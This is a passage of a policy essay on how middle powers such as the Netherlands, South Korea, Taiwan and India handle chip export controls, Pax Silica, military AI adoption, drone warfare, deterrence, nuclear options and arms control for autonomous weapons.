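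In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China and asked the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. The Dutch government published its rules on 30 June 2023, requiring export licences for the most advanced immersion lithography machines from September. Three days after the announcement, China said it would control exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

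In October 2023 the United States went further, claiming authority over exports of two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for both on 7 September 2024, so ASML then applied to Dutch officials for licences instead of American ones.

China's most painful response involved Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control over the company's major decisions. American officials had earlier indicated that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to be replaced for the company to get an exemption from US trade restrictions. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers around the world faced shortages within weeks (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting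 ASML export curbs*). These cheap chips gave China faster leverage than the Netherlands gets from ASML's far more complex machines, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

In April 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China, after which the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. In written answers to parliament, Dutch ministers explained that officials would by default refuse every licence for China, even for repairs to machines that ASML had already delivered (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026). A Chinese trade article, Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), reports that China has about 343 of ASML's immersion machines.

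The Dutch government has tried both to reassure Washington and to resist it. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma signed the Pax Silica declaration in June during a trip to lobby against the US bill to curb ASML's sales. The same week, Dutch chip companies joined a delegation to China (Xu, 2026, *Dutch semiconductor giants join delegation to China as US pushes curbs*). In November the minister told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If the bill became law, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the European Union, according to a Reuters report cited in China's state-run *Global Times* (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

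In December, Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington again, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026). Congress was due to vote on the act that month, but *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) raised the possibility of a delay.

### Whether the Netherlands used power or yielded to it

The main Dutch restrictions on ASML followed American requests, although the government describes its export controls as its own policy. In 2024 it told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the controls treated all countries alike and dealt with risks to national security. That can't be the whole explanation, given the American requests, but the government did decide some of the details. It judges licences case by case, and ASML continued to sell and repair many older machines in China, which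 provided 33 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025.

The Netherlands therefore mostly gave way on whether to restrict sales, but kept some say over how. The MATCH Act is a harder test because the Dutch government is openly refusing something Congress wants. American law can apply to ASML's exports because the machines contain American technology, including EUV light sources that an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego. If the United States enforced the bill over Dutch objections, the Netherlands would not meet the second condition for leverage.

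ASML could survive the loss of its Chinese business. Huxiu cites a Bank of America estimate that a full ban on sales and servicing would cut its revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, and the company made a profit of €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Netherlands would find it harder to threaten the United States in return, because withholding machines from American chipmakers would hurt ASML's customers and might weaken Washington's commitment to defend Europe.

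Using leverage can also destroy it. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that if the company stopped servicing its machines in China, other technicians would take over and the West would permanently lose influence. He has a commercial interest in saying this, but there is a precedent. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) points out that when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up domestic suppliers.

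### South Korea under American chip rules

South Korea had less control than the Netherlands over how American rules affected its companies. In December 2024 Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in South Korea. The same package extended American controls to some chipmaking equipment made abroad, but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which already had similar controls. It did not exempt exports from South Korea. The Dutch had kept more authority over how to apply restrictions that Washington wanted by adopting them themselves.

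Samsung and SK Hynix also have large memory factories in China that need American tools. The United States exempted them from its 2022 restrictions, first for a year and then indefinitely. In August 2025 it announced that it would end the indefinite exemption, and in December it gave them annual approval for 2026 instead. Annual renewal gives Washington a regular opportunity to ask for concessions.

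South Korea could threaten to slow HBM deliveries in response. The American company Micron makes most of the HBM that South Korean companies don't, but it could not quickly fill the gap, so AI companies would suffer. But South Korea would lose export income, and the United States could withhold tools from South Korean factories in China or raise doubts about whether it would defend South Korea. South Korea's leverage is more useful for making American officials hesitate than for winning a particular concession.

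### Pax Silica and India's entry

Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI and chip supply chains, began in December 2025, when the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Taiwan endorsed the declaration in January 2026 without signing it, although the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* calls Taiwan perhaps America's most indispensable partner in AI and chips.

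Members of Pax Silica commit to reducing excessive dependencies, including on China, and to finding reliable suppliers (Focus Taiwan, 2026). The declaration is not legally binding. The United States also makes separate agreements with individual members, and ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* praises this hub-and-spoke design for its flexibility. The design suits the United States better than its partners, which could get more by negotiating together.

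A draft State Department letter would add an informal obligation for governments not to combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined while signing Pax Silica, but the wording is broad enough to cover a joint computing project by Japan, South Korea and Europe. Reuters, which reported on the draft, could not establish whether Washington would send it.

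India was not a founding member of Pax Silica and signed in February 2026. Some people saw the coalition as a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). On that reading, India gained mainly by no longer being outside. The State Department has presented the coalition as more about AI than chips, which fits what India can offer: a huge market and, by a common estimate, about a fifth of the world's chip designers.

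India would still do poorly on the leverage test. Many of its designers work for American companies, and the government could hardly order them to stop. Membership may bring India investment and better access to technology, but it does not yet give it a product it could credibly withhold.

### Ariga's proposal and Washington's preference for speed

Ariga proposes common standards for military AI that would cover procurement and that members of Pax Silica would have to meet to get access to shared computing, supply chains and joint projects. The aim is to apply rules early, because many now take effect only after an armed force has chosen and bought a system, when changing it is expensive. Members would also record where training data came from and report incidents to one another. South Korea and the Netherlands seem well placed to lead, because they make essential hardware and started the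 REAIM summits on responsible military AI.

The United States has openly chosen a different priority. In its 2026 strategy, quoted by Ariga, the Pentagon treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than using AI systems with "imperfect alignment". In February, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Washington has also used Pax Silica to promote lighter rules. In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a statement committing to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

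American policy leaves some room for testing. On 2 June 2026 President Trump created a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models, though three days later he ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Fudan University, 2026). The framework covers only one kind of risk and does not let allies set conditions on American weapons.

Ariga's proposal would fail if it depended on a threat to withhold chips. Even if the Pentagon skips a test, South Korea will not stop exporting memory chips, and Washington knows this. Middle powers could more credibly refuse to allow untested systems in projects they fund. They might also get the United States to agree to incident reports, since reporting a failure after it happens doesn't delay deployment.

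### Pooling computing power, purchases and models

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share the parts of AI that need scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, while each country controls its own applications. The plan concentrates on hospitals, electricity grids, railways and defence maintenance, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than its price. Competing on price would be difficult because China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

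The American companies Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to spend a combined $700 billion or more on capital projects in 2026. South Korea's commitment to sovereign AI and Brookings' figures for European programmes are small by comparison.

| Programme | Amount | Equivalent spending by the five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Public money for EU AI "gigafactories" | €10 billion, about $12 billion | 6 days |
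| The same programme with hoped-for private investment | €30 billion, about $35 billion | 18 days |
| South Korea's sovereign AI commitment | $75 billion | 39 days |
| The EU's wider InvestAI target | €200 billion, about $233 billion | 4 months |

The comparison overstates how much the governments are spending, because their money will be spread over several years. According to Brookings, a credible joint effort would need several hundred billion dollars, far more than the tens of billions that existing programmes could plausibly provide.

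EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and 1 per cent of that would be twice the public funding for the gigafactories. If governments promised to buy a certain amount from shared suppliers, those suppliers could borrow against that income. But governments would have to accept products that might at first be worse or more expensive, and trade rules limit how far they can favour particular countries' firms.

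Every government would also be tempted to let others pay. Suppose ten countries could each give €1 billion to a shared model, and every €1 billion produces €3 billion of benefits, split equally among them. If all ten pay, each gets €3 billion back, a net gain of €2 billion. But a country that refuses while the other nine pay gains €2.7 billion, and a country that pays alone gets back only €300 million.

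Brookings proposes giving access only to those who contribute. A computing centre can enforce this by refusing to run non-members' programs, but anyone can copy a model once its weights are published. A coalition that wants its members to keep contributing therefore has a reason to keep its best models closed.

Members would also disagree about where to build a shared centre. The host gets the jobs, and its laws and courts apply to the site, but it has to supply the electricity and may become a target, as the Gulf states learned. Splitting the centre among several countries would please more governments but make it less useful for training large models.

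Control of a shared computing centre may be the hardest issue to settle. Brookings suggests requiring a supermajority for major decisions, so that no member could dominate or block the rest. In a crisis, however, a member might need computing power before the others could vote. If Japan wanted to use most of the centre's capacity during a Chinese cyberattack to find flaws in its power grid's software, members that traded heavily with China might hesitate to agree. The founding agreement could reserve a fixed share of capacity for each member to use without permission.

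Europe's joint projects have included both successes and failures. At Airbus, a company was responsible for delivering the aircraft, and customers placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a project for a shared European cloud, had a standards association but little capital, and no single party was responsible for a product. It never produced a serious competitor to the American cloud companies.

A coalition might be able to build on Noetra, a Japanese project with investment from 44 companies and organisations. Noetra is developing models for robots and factories, but it will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still restrict its computing supply. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) raises a more basic objection to joint frontier models, which is that open models have usually closed most of the gap with the best models within months, so most states can get good enough AI without training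 their own. If that continues, middle powers would gain more from sharing computers to run existing models than from an expensive attempt to match the best ones.

### Whether chokepoints deter attack

Even if a state can't use a chokepoint as a threat, it may hope the chokepoint will deter an attack. Craig Addison argued in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield* that a war that stopped Taiwan's factories would hurt China's own industry, and that American dependence on the same factories would give the United States a reason to intervene.

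The first part of the shield protects Taiwan only to the extent that China can buy its chips. If China could not buy the best chips, it would lose less from the destruction of the factories, and it might gain if its rival depended on them. American export controls have limited China's access to these chips, and in June 2025 Taiwan itself began to require licences for exports to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. These restrictions have weakened the shield, but it still offers some protection because China buys many other Taiwanese chips.

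American dependence on Taiwan may also decline. In a January 2026 trade deal, Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in the United States. Each new factory there could reduce Washington's need to protect the ones in Taiwan, but Taiwan might have lost American support sooner if its companies had refused to invest.

It is hard to tell from the historical record whether Taiwan's chip factories have discouraged a Chinese invasion. China has not invaded, but it also didn't invade in the decades before Taiwan made advanced chips. The factories have not prevented military pressure. China's large military exercises around the island became more frequent after August 2022, while TSMC's market share was growing.

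Capturing Taiwan's chip factories would bring China little benefit because they need foreign chemicals, parts and engineers. Bloomberg also reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the chipmaking machines remotely. *Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. Either measure might discourage an attacker who wanted to use the factories, but not one who wanted to deprive the United States of them.

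China's claim to Taiwan is older than the chip industry, and Chinese leaders might accept a severe economic loss to enforce it. Taiwan needs its own defences and outside help to make an invasion likely to fail, because its chip factories can only make a war more expensive for China.

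## Building defences that deny a quick victory

Denial means deterring an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Taiwan would achieve this if it could sink enough Chinese landing ships that the surviving troops could not hold a beach. Punishment means threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards, for example by bombing its cities or wrecking its trade.

Suppose a government attacks only if $pB-C>S$, where $p$ is its chance of winning, $B$ is the value of victory, $C$ is the cost of fighting and $S$ is the value of leaving things as they are. If $p$ is 80 per cent, $B$ is 100, $C$ is 30 and $S$ is 20, attacking is worth 50 and the government goes ahead. Defences that halve its chance of winning reduce the value of attacking to 10, so it holds back. If the defender instead threatens a further 60 units of damage, but the attacker sees only a 30 per cent chance of the defender doing so, attacking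 is still worth 32. The threat deters only if the attacker puts that chance at 50 per cent or more.

A weaker state has trouble making a threat to retaliate believable, because a stronger enemy could respond with something worse. Denying a quick victory depends less on its leaders' resolve, since troops under attack will usually fight back.

Punishment also works poorly against small, quick land grabs, according to The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015). Once the attacker holds the territory, the defender has to force it to leave, and Schelling thought forcing an enemy to act was harder than deterring it from acting.

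Defences only have to be good enough to convince an attacker that it will fail or suffer heavy losses, as Concordiam's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* points out. A very determined government may attack despite poor odds, so strategists often add a threat of punishment. Allies can help with both denial and punishment. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* links the ability to reinforce quickly to denial, and posting extra strike forces to punishment.

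It is hard to show that denial has prevented particular wars. A reviewer in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* complained that case studies of Israeli and Japanese missile defence described the defences without showing that they changed any enemy's decision. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) found that air campaigns coerced enemies more effectively through denial than through punishment, but he studied states already in conflict.

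### Money, reorganisation and smart movers

According to Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, whether a state can make use of a military innovation depends on how much money the innovation requires and how much the state's armed forces must reorganise to use it well.

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier but was committed to battleships, so it first valued carriers mainly for launching planes that spotted targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Most countries never tried, preferring to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's book review *The Diffusion of Military Power*. States can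 also respond to an innovation by finding an ally or moving towards neutrality, according to Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

The first two rows below follow Horowitz's cases. The other three are rough judgements based on his theory.

| Innovation | Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Likely users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | Very high | Very high | A few rich navies |
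| Nuclear weapons | High, but falling over time | Low | Great powers first, then some poorer states |
| Software that sorts drone video | Low once someone has trained it | Low | Most armed forces |
| AI that steers a drone in its final approach | Low | Moderate | Most forces that already use drones |
| AI that coordinates a whole battle | Probably high | Very high | A few leading militaries and their allies |

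Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, described two ways military AI might spread. If it grew out of commercial products, many countries could copy it and nobody would stay ahead for long. If the most useful systems had no civilian equivalent, the leading militaries might keep their advantage. Training a model takes much more computing power than running it, so a state may be able to use a model it could not have trained.

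He also expected AI to appeal to rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Canada, because it lets them replace soldiers with machines. That would help a country that can't recruit enough troops, provided its armed forces are willing to change. Air forces run by fighter pilots, for example, have been slow to invest in drones.

Frank Hoffman thinks middle powers may find such changes easier. In *Expanding Diffusion Theory* (2026), a guest article for the defence analyst Mick Ryan's newsletter, he observes that they rarely start military revolutions but often adopt them successfully. They have smaller bureaucracies and can watch what works elsewhere before choosing a few capabilities that suit them. Hoffman calls states that do this well "smart movers". He accepts that a state can gain a lot by moving first, but it also bears higher costs, may back the wrong technology and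 can lose its lead to a second mover. Ryan argues in *Fast Following* (2026) that copying, improving and fielding proven innovations quickly is now an essential military skill, and that Western armed forces have been slow to develop it.

Small bureaucracies don't guarantee good choices, though. Horowitz cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army after independence, which showed that weaker militaries often imitate stronger ones even when this doesn't suit them. A state that follows others' innovations also needs a foreign war to learn from, and its enemy can study the same war. Hoffman's advice is therefore most useful to a state that knows which attack it fears, because it can judge foreign innovations by how well they would help against that attack.

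### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenia for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh and won. Cai and Zhang use the war to argue that military AI helps weaker states. They say drone swarms with AI target recognition gave a medium-sized power overwhelming superiority at minimal cost.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) give a different explanation. Azerbaijan's main armed drone, the Turkish TB2, depended on a radio link to a human operator. Some of Azerbaijan's Israeli loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, could home in on radar signals by themselves, but they used decades-old technology, not machine learning.

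Azerbaijan's tactics mattered more. It converted old An-2 biplanes into remotely piloted decoys and flew them towards Armenian positions. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the decoys, they revealed their locations, and Azerbaijan attacked them. It destroyed about 60 air-defence systems early in the war, mostly Soviet-era models, some of which could not track small targets. Armenia shot down only about 26 drones and loitering munitions.

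Azerbaijan was also the stronger side. The two countries had spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion a year to Armenia's $638 million. Turkey supplied drones, electronic-warfare units and skilled personnel, and according to some accounts, Turkish commanders oversaw the drone campaign. Late in the war, Russian jamming equipment and more modern missiles began to stop Azerbaijani drones, but these defences were too few and came too late.

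Calcara and colleagues found that in Libya and Syria, groups close to defeat did not save themselves by quickly building or buying drones, and that foreigners supplied and operated most of the drones that mattered. But their study covers drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms, so it can't show whether the small, cheap ones used in Ukraine help a weaker side.

### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine stopped Russia's advance on Kyiv in spring 2022 mainly with artillery, anti-tank missiles, mobile air defences and determined infantry. Some observers credited the TB2 drone with a decisive role early in the full-scale invasion, a claim that Lawfare compares to the earlier hype about Nagorno-Karabakh. AI guidance spread widely only later, so it helped Ukraine to keep fighting after Russia's attempt at a quick victory had failed.

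A first-person-view (FPV) drone carries explosives and sends video to a pilot, who flies it into the target, but Russian jamming often breaks the radio link just before impact. Once the pilot chooses a target, AI guidance software tracks it and steers the drone through the final several hundred metres, even if the link fails. According to Trench Art, short-range FPV drones got this technology on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

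In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The CSIS report estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Raising each drone's chance of hitting from 15 to 75 per cent would raise the chance that at least one of two drones hits from 28 to 94 per cent. According to The Decoder, units could send one or two drones at a target instead of eight or nine.

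CSIS based its report on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, and manufacturers have a reason to report good results. The true improvement probably varies with jamming, weather and the pilot's skill, and a hit does not always destroy a vehicle. But even if AI only doubled the hit rate, it would halve the number of drones needed per hit.

CSIS found no system in use that handled everything from finding a target to striking it, but later weapons automate more of the process. Janes (2026) reported in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres and has an optical system designed to detect, track and attack targets by itself. It is less clear how often Ukrainian crews let it choose a target without approval.

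Ukraine retrained publicly available AI models on its own combat data rather than training all its AI from scratch (Breaking Defense, 2025). This supports Horowitz's expectation that commercial AI would spread quickly. Even so, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) lists substantial computing power, large stores of data and long testing among the requirements for AI drones. A country at peace may have the computing power but lack the combat data.

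Russia has adapted too, fielding drones that trail a fibre-optic cable so that radio jamming can't affect them, and it keeps improving its Lancet loitering munition. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* reports that a Russian reconnaissance drone that works with an export version of the Lancet can now detect and track targets automatically. Camouflage and decoys also change, so software that recognised Russian vehicles last year needs new data to keep working.

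Outside support has been essential to Ukraine's defence. The Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, counted about €267 billion in aid to Ukraine in the first three years of the war, and foreign satellites, intelligence and air-defence missiles did what cheap drones could not. Drones have made it harder for large forces to advance unseen, which usually helps the defender. But Russia can also use them to defend the land it has taken, and both sides now have AI guidance. Military AI has so far helped well-supported defenders more reliably than weak states in general.

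### Taiwan's drones

Taiwan would need to stop an invasion fleet at sea or on the beaches, where ships and landing craft have little cover. In 2025 its defence ministry planned to buy nearly 50,000 domestically made drones over the following two years. The government aimed to be able to make 180,000 a year by 2028.

Taiwan's drone production started from a low level. DSET, a Taiwanese research institute, estimated that the island made 8,000 to 10,000 drones in 2024. RUSI had estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 a month, so Taiwan's annual output would have replaced about one month of Ukrainian losses. Taiwan also wants to avoid Chinese parts, which makes its drones more expensive.

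Politics has also slowed Taiwan's plans. In November 2025, President Lai Ching-te proposed a special defence budget of about $40 billion over eight years, including roughly 200,000 drones. Opposition parties, which held a majority in the legislature, repeatedly blocked debate on the bill that winter. Taiwan has foreign suppliers too, and in 2024 the United States approved the sale of about 1,000 attack drones.

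Taiwan can't simply copy Ukraine. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, far beyond the range of most small FPV drones, so they would mainly be useful against ships close to shore and troops on land. Larger aerial drones, sea drones and anti-ship missiles would have to attack the fleet earlier. Ukraine also receives supplies overland from Poland, while China could blockade Taiwan. Taiwan therefore needs large stocks of drones and spare parts before a war, but old drones lose value as jamming and software improve, so it could store airframes and batteries and update the guidance software regularly.

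### Holding out after the first attack

To deny an attacker a quick victory, a small state needs forces and services that can survive the opening missile strikes, jamming and cyberattacks. It can spread weapons among many sites, move them often and give local commanders orders that remain valid if they lose contact with headquarters. However, dispersed units are harder to supply and control, and they need regular practice.

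Some of the most effective measures are simple. During the 2020 fighting in Idlib, Syria, Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones. Calcara and colleagues describe how the Syrian army then switched from mobile phones to paper messages, and Turkey abruptly lost much of its advantage. In Libya, air-defence crews switched off their radars, used optical sensors to find drones, and shot several down. Both methods are slower, but armed forces can practise them cheaply.

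Civilian services need similar backups. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by driving to substations and closing circuit breakers by hand, which they could do because the grid still had manual controls. A utility that replaces its engineers with automated control may save money but lose the ability to restore power this way.

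Communications need more than one route. In February 2023, Taiwan's Matsu islands lost both of their undersea internet cables and relied on a limited microwave link for weeks. Satellites offer another route, but they may leave a state dependent on a single foreign company, such as Starlink's owner, SpaceX. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that Taiwan also prioritises protecting the energy, water and transport that its chip factories need. Hospitals and command posts use many of the same networks.

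After cyberattacks disrupted its banks, media and government websites in 2007, Estonia invested heavily in cyber defence. It built up a volunteer cyber unit and now hosts a NATO-accredited cyber-defence centre. It also keeps copies of important government records in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" under Estonian control. If an attacker destroyed every data centre in Estonia, the government could still prove who owned a house or was owed a pension.

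AI shortens the time defenders have to repair their software. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises showed that middle powers are stronger when they work together. Suppose ten countries each have a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw before an attacker does. If they search independently and share what they find, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one finds it in time. If all ten use the same AI model in the same way, they may find and miss the same flaws, and the chance could stay close to 10 per cent. A coalition should therefore use several models and some human teams.

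Sharing also involves a risk, since an attacker could exploit a list of unrepaired flaws. Members could first send details only to the people who can repair the software, then tell everyone else once a repair exists. The coalition would also need engineers to help its poorer members install repairs.

### Which defences calm a crisis

A weapon adds pressure to strike first if its owner must use it early or lose it, or if it can destroy what an enemy relies on to retaliate. Some weapons meet both conditions.

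| Capability | Useful after the enemy strikes first? | Threat to a neighbour's nuclear forces | Likely effect in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden short-range drones, mines and mobile anti-ship missiles | Yes | Usually little | Calming |
| Backup communications and manual controls | Yes | None | Calming |
| Air and missile defences | Yes, if they survive | Indirect | Usually calming |
| Long-range missiles at a few known bases | Perhaps not | Moderate to high | Adds pressure |
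| Long-range missiles linked to AI that tracks mobile launchers | Only if the missiles survive | High | Adds most pressure |

Air and missile defences protect people without the escalation risk of a counterstrike. But a neighbour with a small nuclear force may fear that an enemy with such defences would destroy most of its missiles on the ground and shoot down the rest. Defences can also be expensive to use. Cai and Zhang mention American ships firing costly interceptors at cheap Houthi drones over the Red Sea. This expense is one reason to develop cheap interceptor drones.

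*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that long-range conventional missiles combined with AI tracking may threaten a neighbour's mobile nuclear weapons, even if the country that owns the missiles does not intend this. South Korea's Kill Chain strategy is openly intended to find and destroy North Korean missiles before launch, which adds to North Korea's temptation to automate.

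Whether a weapon is destabilising depends on where it is based as well as on its range. A drone that flies 200 kilometres could not reach mainland China's missile bases from most of Japan, but from Lithuania it could reach Russia's exclave of Kaliningrad, where Russia keeps nuclear-capable Iskander launchers. A government needs to compare each weapon's range with the locations of its neighbour's nuclear forces.

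Small states and middle powers still have good reason to want long-range weapons. If a defender can't hit airfields and missile depots, its enemy can attack from safety for as long as it has ammunition. Ukraine has used long-range strikes to make that harder. A state that needs such weapons can reduce the danger by aiming mainly at conventional bases and supplies, keeping the weapons mobile so that it doesn't have to fire early, and not connecting them to systems that track nuclear launchers. Its neighbour can't verify all of this, but it may see that the state hasn't bought the sensors needed to find nuclear launchers or practised attacking them.

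Short-range weapons also carry risks if they fire automatically. A sentry gun on a tense border could kill soldiers who had got lost. South Korea developed a semi-autonomous gun, the SGR-A1, for the demilitarised zone. Requiring a person to approve each shot would reduce the risk, although it might slow the response to a large attack.

### Nuclear weapons as the extreme option

A state that doubts its allies may want nuclear weapons. Many states that could have built them chose American protection instead, as the Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Horowitz's book notes. That choice looks less attractive if the protection becomes less reliable while the United States and China pull ahead in AI. A middle power may be unable to afford frontier AI, but the basic technology of nuclear weapons is 80 years old, and knowledge of it has spread. With a few surviving warheads, a state could threaten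 terrible damage however advanced its enemy's conventional forces became. It might also expect nuclear weapons to leave it more independent than joining an AI coalition in which others had a vote.

AI might also make nuclear threats more believable. An enemy may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war over a border town, but it can't count on the same restraint from an automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) discuss how AI could make nuclear threats more effective in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. In their earlier paper, *Out of the Loop*, they tested the idea in survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public, using an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. They found that automation could make threats more credible but stressed that it would also be extremely dangerous.

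In South Korea, 76 per cent of people favoured a national nuclear arsenal in a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a research centre in Seoul. Support might fall once people faced the consequences. South Korea promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. It could withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, but other states could still impose sanctions. These could cut off the imported uranium that fuels its nuclear power stations, which produce roughly 30 per cent of its electricity. The United States might also reduce its military support, leading to the abandonment that South Koreans feared.

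A state seeking nuclear weapons may be in most danger before its arsenal is ready. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 with support from cyber operations. North Korea got through this period partly because its artillery could devastate Seoul and because China did not want North Korea to collapse. Most other states could not threaten such immediate harm. AI may also make secret programmes harder to hide by helping intelligence agencies notice unusual purchases, construction or travel by scientists.

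Even a finished arsenal might not be secure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, and a new nuclear state would probably be behind in AI. It would start with so few launchers that one attack could destroy them all, and it would have inexperienced crews and few hiding places. Foreign states would also watch the new force by satellite from its first exercise, collecting plenty of examples to train software to find it.

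Submarines are harder to find, but they take many years to build. OpenAI considers a scenario in which AI packs a century of progress in military science into every decade. By the time the United States deployed the last of its planned Columbia-class missile submarines, science might already have advanced well beyond what the designers expected by the end of that submarine's service. OpenAI does not predict this, but a state that began a submarine programme today would be betting that submarines will remain hard to find for several decades.

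Nuclear weapons would also be a poor answer to many of the dangers that AI creates. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war because a foreign company had switched off its cloud service or hackers had shut down a port. A state that decided to build nuclear weapons would still need air defences, dispersed forces and working communications to fight smaller wars and to survive until its first weapons were ready.

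## Seeking limits on military AI and superintelligence

If a state builds better defences, its neighbours may do the same, leaving everyone poorer and no safer. They might all be better off accepting limits. A government that wants limits on military AI has to decide what to limit, where to negotiate, and whether to go ahead if the United States, China or Russia refuses to take part.

### What to limit

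Governments could restrict a kind of weapon, such as drones that choose people as targets. They could restrict how a decision is made, for example by requiring a human to order any nuclear launch. Or they could set rules of conduct, such as how close an uncrewed ship may come to another country's naval ships.

Most negotiations so far have concerned autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on those that behave unpredictably or target people, and limits on the targets of the rest and on where and when they are used. Many of Ukraine's AI-guided drones would probably not count as autonomous because a pilot chooses the target, but a drone that searched for its own targets would.

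Rules of this kind aim to protect civilians, not to prevent escalation. An autonomous drone could spare every civilian and still destroy a radar that Russia uses to watch for nuclear attack. A state that mainly fears escalation would also want limits on attacking anything with a nuclear role, whether a person or a machine chooses the target.

### Why software is hard to verify

Arms control treaties have usually limited things that inspectors or satellites can count, such as missiles. But two drones that look identical may run different software, so that one needs an operator's approval to attack and the other doesn't. The owner could also switch a drone from one version to the other with an update after the inspectors leave.

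Letting inspectors read the software would not solve the problem. Armed forces would refuse, because an enemy who studied the code could learn how to fool the system. Even if they agreed, nobody can reliably work out what a neural network will do in every situation by examining the millions or billions of numbers it consists of.

Inspectors could test the weapon instead. If a drone completes $n$ independent trials without making a forbidden attack, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would make one in fewer than about $3/n$ of such cases. After 3,000 clean trials the limit would be one in 1,000, so 10,000 flights could still produce up to ten forbidden attacks. Inspectors would also learn little about situations they had not thought to test.

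Inspectors could check that armed forces use the software that passed by recording its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and comparing it with the fingerprint of the software on drones in service. They would need access to working weapons, which a state at war is unlikely to give. It is easier to police limits on what outsiders can see, such as how many drones a state has near a border or whether it announced an exercise.

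### The weapons convention in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement to which states can add binding protocols on particular weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. States adopted its most recent protocol in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

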